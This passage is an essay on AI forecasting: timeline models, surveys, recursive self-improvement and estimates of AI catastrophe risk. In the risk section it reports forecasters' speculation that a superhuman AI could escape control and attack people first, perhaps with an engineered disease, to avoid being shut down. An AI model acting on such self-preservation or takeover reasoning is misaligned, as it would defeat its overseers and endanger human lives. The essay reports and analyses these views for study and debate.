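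The date is even more uncertain if several discoveries are missing. Suppose that the necessary discoveries arrive at random, on average once every five years. The chance that AI researchers will have all they need within ten years is 86% if they need one, 32% if they need three, and 2% if they need six. Nobody knows how many they need or how often such discoveries occur. Popper's argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasting the date, but it explains why a forecaster needs some substitute for a list of the missing discoveries. If existing methods are enough, no discoveries are missing and his argument doesn't apply.

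### Treating each year as a trial

Tom Davidson's substitute was the record of failure. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and afterwards learned only how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had built AGI. Each year counts as a trial that might have succeeded. If p is the probability that the person would have given to success in the first year, then after n failures

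chance of success in the next year = 1 ÷ (n + 1/p)

If p is 1/300, the chance of success in a given year falls from 1 in 300 at the start to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. If p is 1/100, it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 164. After n years of failure, the chance of success at some point in the next m years is m ÷ (n + 1/p + m − 1). The table applies this formula to the 16 years from 2020 to 2036.

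| First-trial probability (p) | Chance in the next year, as of 2020 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 0.61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 1.5% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson rejects because it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years of research. He prefers a p between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice, based partly on past cases. The 11 ambitious scientific and technological achievements he lists took a median of 75 years. Fewer than one technology per century has changed work as much as AGI would, which suggests a p below 1/100. He calls all these arguments fairly weak.

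The choice of p largely determines the result. With a p of 1/300, 64 years of failure reduce the annual chance by less than a fifth, so someone who gets a very low probability for 2036 would have had to think in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds of years.

Davidson's answer also depends on what he counts as a trial. When he counted researchers' working years instead of calendar years, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted increases in training compute, it rose to 15%, because he expected compute to grow so quickly that many trials would fall in the next few years. He weighted these versions by intuition, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

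One reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, called the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. In his report, Davidson answers a similar objection by saying that his results come from the inputs and would barely change under a different framework. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it makes the weakness of the inputs matter more.

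No system met Davidson's definition by the end of 2026, which adds six more failures to the formula. With a p of 1/300, they lower the annual chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The formula doesn't include how much models improved in those six years. Davidson left out such evidence on purpose because he wanted a starting point that forecasters could adjust. It was useful in 2021 because it showed that past failure alone was a poor reason to dismiss AGI by 2036, but it is of little use in judging whether AGI is more likely to arrive in 2028 or 2035.

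### Comparing computers with brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate from biology how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, then projected when someone would be able to afford that much compute.

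Her lowest anchor was a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to become a skilled adult, learning takes 10^24 operations. Her highest anchor was evolution. She estimated that all our ancestors' nervous systems together performed about 10^41 operations. Other anchors combined the brain's size with guesses about how much data a model of that size would need. Cotra weighted the anchors and got a median date of about 2050.

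The weights mattered most, because the anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. At fivefold growth a year, developers would need 24 years to cover that range, even if they never ran short of chips or money. Cotra acknowledged how subjective the weights were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had shown that a computer program needs the same amount of computation as a brain. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict computers with human-level computing power by 2010. Computers reached that level roughly on time, but nobody knew how to make them think.

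Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as Cotra's lifetime anchor and did not transform the economy, so that anchor was too low if taken literally. Cotra expected better methods to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen about fivefold between 2019 and 2025, but Patel and Han's experiments suggest that it fell about 44-fold. In 2022, two years after her forecast, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. Her model remains useful for showing which quantities matter. Growth in compute is one of the easier ones to forecast, but the amount needed is still a guess.

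### Extending the length of tasks

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied on the growth of METR's time horizon rather than on biology. In its scenario, AI can do all the work of the best programmers by March 2027, then speeds up AI research and becomes vastly more capable than people within a year.

A forecaster who extrapolates the trend in time horizons has to choose a threshold and decide whether the doubling time will stay constant. In one version of the group's model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The group argued that later doublings should be easier because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project. Shortening the doubling time in this way has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.5 months and the threshold is a task of 2,000 hours, about a year of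 work.

| Starting time horizon | Months to threshold, constant doubling time | Months to threshold, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 | 31 |
| 1 second | 103 | 41 |

With a constant doubling time, a starting point 3,600 times lower delays the result by more than four years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only ten months, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the group's model in 2025 for this insensitivity to the starting point. The forecast depends on the assumed 10% far more than on how good today's models are, and METR had too little data to test that figure.

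In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then. In April 2026 the group moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, after task lengths had grown faster than expected. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tried other growth rates in the new model. An AI able to automate all AI research would arrive around February 2027 if task lengths doubled every month, and around August 2027 if they doubled every two months. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is longer than both.

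The scenario's predicted date had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. Its authors estimate that events have moved somewhat more slowly than they predicted, whereas Mowshowitz argues that AI's effect on AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because the scenario contains many forecasts.

### Asking the experts

Surveys of AI researchers are another possible basis for forecasts. The largest series comes from the research group AI Impacts, beginning with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, in a separate question, when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of each.

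| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. A machine that could do every task could do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, yet in 2023 the forecasts for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. Researchers also gave later dates when asked how likely success was by a given year than when asked in which year it would reach a given probability.

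Hanson got a much later estimate by asking AI researchers about past progress. He asked how far their own specialty had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and most said about 5 to 10% of the way. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. This estimate is attractive because it relies on researchers' direct experience, but it assumes that the pace will not change.

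The 2016 respondents also made shorter-term forecasts that can be checked. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which ChatGPT could arguably do in 2022. They expected AI to succeed in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, around 2050, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Their estimate of 2027 for a machine that can drive a truck looks like one of their better ones. The survey medians are good evidence of what researchers think and how much they disagree, but not of when AI will match human experts, because changing the wording of the question can move the answer by 69 years.

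### A detailed forecast that did well

Some forecasters have predicted several years of AI development in detail. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". He later founded the AI Futures Project and led the work on *AI 2027*. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

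Kokotajlo predicted that excitement about chatbots would build through 2023 and that the best models would cost more than $100 million to train. He expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer before they answered, in groups he called "bureaucracies". That is a good description of reasoning models and teams of AI agents. He expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026 but not to affect economic growth by then. He also foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he put them in 2024 and they began in 2022.

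His largest error was predicting that by 2026 AI would fill the internet with persuasive political messages and divide it into separate systems for people of different ideologies. He also wrongly expected companies to open new chip factories quickly enough to end the chip shortage in 2024. He correctly expected agents that could use a computer and talk to people, but thought developers would make them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Developers instead used programming, mathematics and web research.

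Kokotajlo says he worked forward one year at a time by asking what the obvious next step would be. A program that predicts text well can be trained to write it, then to make notes while it thinks, then to use tools. Popper's argument is a weak objection to this method, because the basic ideas already existed in 2021. Kokotajlo had to judge which of them would work and how soon, and he admits to some luck with the exact years.

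Kokotajlo's record deserves less weight than a scored set of forecasts because he graded himself, many of his statements were too vague to score, and people are revisiting his 2021 essay partly because it turned out well. Even a good scenario will rarely be right in every detail. If it makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, there is only an 11% chance that all ten will. Still, he made many specific claims that few others were making in 2021, and a large share were right, so it would be a mistake to dismiss detailed AI forecasts as guesswork.

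Collier asked how much this should increase confidence in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo said somewhat. He pointed out that the newer scenario covers fewer years but more technological transitions, including AI taking over AI research, which has no counterpart in the 2021 essay.

### Which transition is the precedent?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that transition in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both thought machines as capable as people would greatly speed up progress. They disagreed about how sudden the change would be and whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

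Hanson took economic history as his reference class. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years after they began to farm, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth therefore became about 280 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. If another transition multiplied growth by a similar amount, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. But Hanson expected this growth to be spread across many companies that bought from and copied each other, as it was with farming and industry, so that one firm's innovation would not let it overtake everyone else.

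Yudkowsky thought the evolution of human intelligence was the better precedent. Since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, our brains have become about three times as large. This modest biological change let people do things, such as going to the moon, that chimpanzees could not have done with any amount of extra time. He also argued that farming and industry did not change the human brain, whereas an AI could improve the system doing the inventing. He therefore thought a small team might build a program that improved itself beyond anyone's control within days or weeks.

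Hanson replied that economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation on a lot of data, and that he distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested that way. Yudkowsky answered that a surface resemblance between events does not show that they have the same cause. This is the reference class problem again. Hanson had only two transitions to reason from and Yudkowsky had one, and neither could show that his examples shared a mechanism with self-improving software.

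Competition in AI up to 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have stayed within months of each other, copied each other's methods and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment, and no small team has moved far ahead of them. Yudkowsky came closer on the source of ability, because one general learning method produced skill in many fields, whereas Hanson had expected a slow accumulation of specialised tools. But they disagree mainly about what happens after AI can do research without people, so evidence from before then can't settle the dispute.

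### The condition for acceleration

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), better AI does more research, which produces better AI. This loop does not guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the historical doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Engineers used computers to design better computers, a similar feedback loop, yet the semiconductor industry's rate of progress stayed roughly constant.

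Suppose that each doubling of AI capability multiplies research output by a factor k, and that the next doubling takes h times as much research as the last. Then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × h ÷ k

Progress speeds up if k is larger than h. The table shows what happens after a doubling that took 12 months, using invented values for k and h.

| k | h | Next four doublings (months each) |
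|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 10.4, 9.0, 7.8, 6.8 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 13.8, 16.0, 18.4, 21.3 |

A small difference between k and h leads to very different outcomes. In the top row, the doublings get so short that an infinite number would fit into the next six and a half years. Limits on chips, electricity and experiments would prevent that, but capability could rise a long way first. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI still helps with research. If companies also buy more chips and hire more people, progress can continue at a steady pace even when h is larger than k.

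Nobody has measured k and h well for AI research, partly because research output doesn't rise in proportion to how fast people work. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding has a limited effect if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If programmers spend half their time on code and AI makes that half eight times faster, the whole job takes 56% as long as before, so they work only about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double their speed.

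Experiments also need compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI capabilities to improve at twice the usual rate. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding new methods, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. The easy ideas run out after some months at the higher pace, which raises her rough estimate to ten times as fast.

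Other estimates of how much faster researchers would need to work to double the pace of AI progress are much lower or much higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates about five times as fast, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or 40 times. The table shows how two levels of researcher speed-up would affect overall progress under each estimate, if progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed.

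| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress | Progress if researchers are 4 times as fast | Progress if researchers are 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Cotra | 10 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 40 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up by November, according to Cotra. Such reports are weak evidence. The April figure came from an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved enormously since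 then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic has published a more systematic measure of how much research its models do. It collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

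Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated this rapid rise and concluded that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it by the end of that year. The forecast depends heavily on which curve is used. The odds that Claude led a piece of work rose at least 35-fold in six months, and another 35-fold rise would bring its share of work led to 92% by February 2027. If the share instead grew by the same number of percentage points as before, it would reach about half by then. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to automate.

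The share of tasks AI leads also doesn't measure research speed. If AI led a quarter of the work but people still had to choose the experiments and wait for the results, research might not go much faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 is more relevant because it concerns the models themselves. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

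The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The figures also depend on an index whose units may not be equal, and they mostly cover well-specified tasks.

Even if progress has doubled, AI need not be the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration on the public index in 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which relied on a method devised by people. Anthropic interviewed the staff involved in the jump with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and likewise credited it to human research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.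 METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The 80% figure matters most for self-improvement, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking it. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own descriptions have also varied. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of the same report contained figures from which METR calculated a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

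The assessment surprised well-informed forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and warned that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in that time. But a year of doubled speed can't show whether k is larger than h, because a company whose models have just become good at research would get a burst of progress in either case. Only the following doublings would show whether the burst lasts.

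### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress around the October release of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and to investment in the organisation.

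On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement process ran without people.

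The research process is unlikely to have changed much in six weeks. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one describes how much of the work AI does and the other describes how fast the field is progressing. AI can do much of the work that sustains progress without raising the overall rate, as computers did in chip design. Releasing four models in five weeks also does not show that the best model improved faster, since a company can make several products from one advance. An executive promoting new products has a reason to emphasise AI's contribution, and people writing a safety report may have a reason to be cautious about it.

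The difference between Google and Anthropic may be real. Anthropic could have better models for research, use them more heavily, or depend less on the kinds of work that AI can't yet do. The difference may also come from the measurements, since each company uses its own index and METR's estimate for Anthropic falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone's models.

Better data could settle some of this within a year or two. By Cotra's reasoning, Anthropic can keep improving its models at twice the old rate only if AI speeds up its researchers more and more, because each new method is harder to find than the last. If the doubled rate continues through 2027 while compute grows at its usual pace, that would be strong evidence that AI's help is increasing fast enough to offset this growing difficulty. If progress falls back towards its earlier rate while Claude leads a growing share of the work, the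 difficulty of finding new methods or a shortage of compute is probably outweighing AI's help.

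## How likely is an AI catastrophe?

If AI speeds up its own progress, people will have less time to find and fix its dangers. Some researchers fear that an AI system more capable than people could escape human control and kill most or all of humanity. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and no theory predicts how likely one is. Many experts have published probabilities anyway, and critics argue that governments should not act on these estimates.

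### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants underestimated AI's benchmark scores, was mainly about risks like these. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for AI-caused catastrophe and extinction that Rose Hadshar reported with the Forecasting Research Institute.

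| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Members of each group also disagreed with each other. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the top quarter gave 1% or more, and the bottom quarter gave figures too close to zero to read on the published chart.

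Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI.

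Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions live in remote places and people would defend themselves. Those who gave high estimates thought an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, perhaps with an engineered disease, and would need to succeed only once.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. They wrote that this would be less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

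In 2023 the organisers tried again with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, whose forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers also looked for questions that events would answer soon and that might bring the groups together, but they expected the answer to one of the best of these to close the gap by about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, major population decline, very low well-being or other severe harm within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so part of their dispute was about the timing and severity of the harm.

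### Newer estimates

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the medians are 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, they are 5% and 10%. Any overall estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on a forecast of AI capability, which has no reliable basis.

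The panel also considered much smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, so the usual gap between the groups nearly disappeared. Forecasters have far more precedents to draw on here, because industrial accidents and cyberattacks have already done harm on roughly this scale.

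Estimates from different studies are hard to combine. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance of even a smaller disaster by 2031. Some of the difference arises because the 18 risks overlap and because the 272 experts used a broad definition of catastrophe, which included financial losses above $100 billion and intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

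Estimates also depend on who is asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. On one question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly different version of the question to people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard, and their median answer was about 50%. Individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), both from computer scientists, though people do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

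Members of the public gave the least stable answers. In surveys linked to the XPT, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers changed the question's format and accompanying examples. This 750,000-fold difference suggests that many respondents had no particular number in mind until someone asked them.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

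Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these figures mostly measure how much different groups worry about AI. They considered the reference classes that forecasters had proposed, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They argued that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory of technological progress and government comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. They read the reasons that XPT participants gave and found speculation of the kind anyone might offer, without quantitative models.

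Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk too, but they find these less persuasive and leave them aside because people use high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions.

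Small differences between estimates can have large consequences for policy. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify halting AI development, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Officials may also misjudge what a probability means. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that.

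Their objection is limited to public policy. They do not mind researchers making such forecasts, or companies using them in private decisions.

### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two forecasters who differ only in that one never gives a probability below 1%. Their track records could hardly show which is more accurate, because luck affects their scores far more than that difference does. Under the logarithmic score, the more accurate forecaster's advantage averages only about 0.01² ÷ 4, or 0.000025 points per forecast. Luck shifts the score on a single forecast by about 0.3 points, about 12,000 times as much. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes about 12,000², or 144 million, forecasts to reduce it to the size of the advantage. Under the Brier score, the advantage is about 0.01³ ÷ 3, and the number of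 forecasts needed rises to roughly a trillion.

Those enormous numbers depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect them equally on the 99% of events where they agree, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million would be even easier to detect, because if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events would happen.

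Scoring forecasts can expose exaggerated probabilities for rare events more easily than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but only when the forecasts cover hundreds of comparable events. No comparable events exist for extinction by AI, and people who forecast other rare events well may not forecast this one well.

Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the XPT's organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with a median of 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts compared with 3% among all AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and skill at predicting what colleagues believe may have little to do with whether the colleagues are right.

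Results from the tournament's short-range questions do not settle the matter either. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The similar accuracy seems to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument that superforecasters' estimates deserve the most weight, if anyone's do, because superforecasters usually outperform experts.

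### Reasons to give a number anyway

Molly Hickman, who has worked at Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that people who avoid numbers still make claims about the future, using words such as "unlikely" or "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. She imagined one person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

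The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the risk this person started with. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody would have noticed it if the person had called the risk negligible instead of giving numbers.

Hickman also values forecasts because people can watch them change. Metaculus's estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Newspapers were publishing confident and contradictory opinions during this time, while Metaculus gave readers a single figure, updated as evidence came in. The example is less useful for judging extinction estimates, because war has many precedents and the forecast could be checked within weeks.

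Other defenders argue that a government that refuses to name a probability still has to decide what to do, and that its decision implies one. Suppose a restriction on AI costs $500 billion and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that officials value the loss from the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if

probability of catastrophe > $500 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 5%

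A government that rejects the restriction because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 5%. The XPT superforecasters' median of 2.13% would support that decision, but the AI experts' 12% would not. The argument shows that governments cannot avoid judging whether the risk is above 5%, but it doesn't help them make that judgment. It also applies only to governments that decide by weighing expected costs and benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state needs reasons its citizens could accept before it limits their freedom. A state that follows this principle might reject the restriction without judging whether the risk is above 5%.

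When we know little about a risk, a low estimate is no safer than a high one. Suppose an analyst's model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. Anyone who claims the risk is tiny therefore needs to be very sure of their reasoning. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly noted that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor had called restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is also a forecast. They answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. That is a principle about government, and a person can accept it while believing the risk is high.

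An estimate of AI risk depends on what the forecaster expects people to do about it. Scientists can calculate how often large asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to stop them. AI has no such baseline, because developers work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave low estimates partly because they expected effective regulation. A government that cited those estimates as a reason not to regulate would weaken one of the assumptions behind them.

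### Looking for precedents

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff tried to provide what Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. He collected several classes of event that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to and estimated how often each had led to extinction or something like it. The table gives his figures for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
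|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly intelligent or invasive species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species comparison, which shows how much these estimates depend on judgement. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the estimate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have caused no extinctions, so counting all eight lowers the estimate to 6.25%. Counting all 450 or so species of primate lowers it to 0.11%.

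He had no extinctions to count for inventions, so he used a formula much like Laplace's rule of succession. If n threatening inventions have caused no extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will cause one is 1 ÷ (2n + 2). Nine broad categories of invention give 5%, while about 80 separate inventions give 0.6%. The absence of past extinctions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone alive to count would find none, however dangerous the inventions were.

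Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. The ordinary weighted mean across the classes is about 4%, but a geometric mean, which gives low estimates much more influence, is about 0.03%. He describes the work as rough and encourages readers to adjust the results.

His range shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on. Someone who gives 10% probably has to rely heavily on the fate of other species, and a critic can then ask whether hunting and habitat loss resemble anything an AI would do. Freitas-Groff thinks they do in a general sense, because in both cases a more capable newcomer uses resources without regard for its neighbours. Most of his classes give no support to the view that extinction is more likely than not. They also count against dismissing the risk as fantasy,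 since even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

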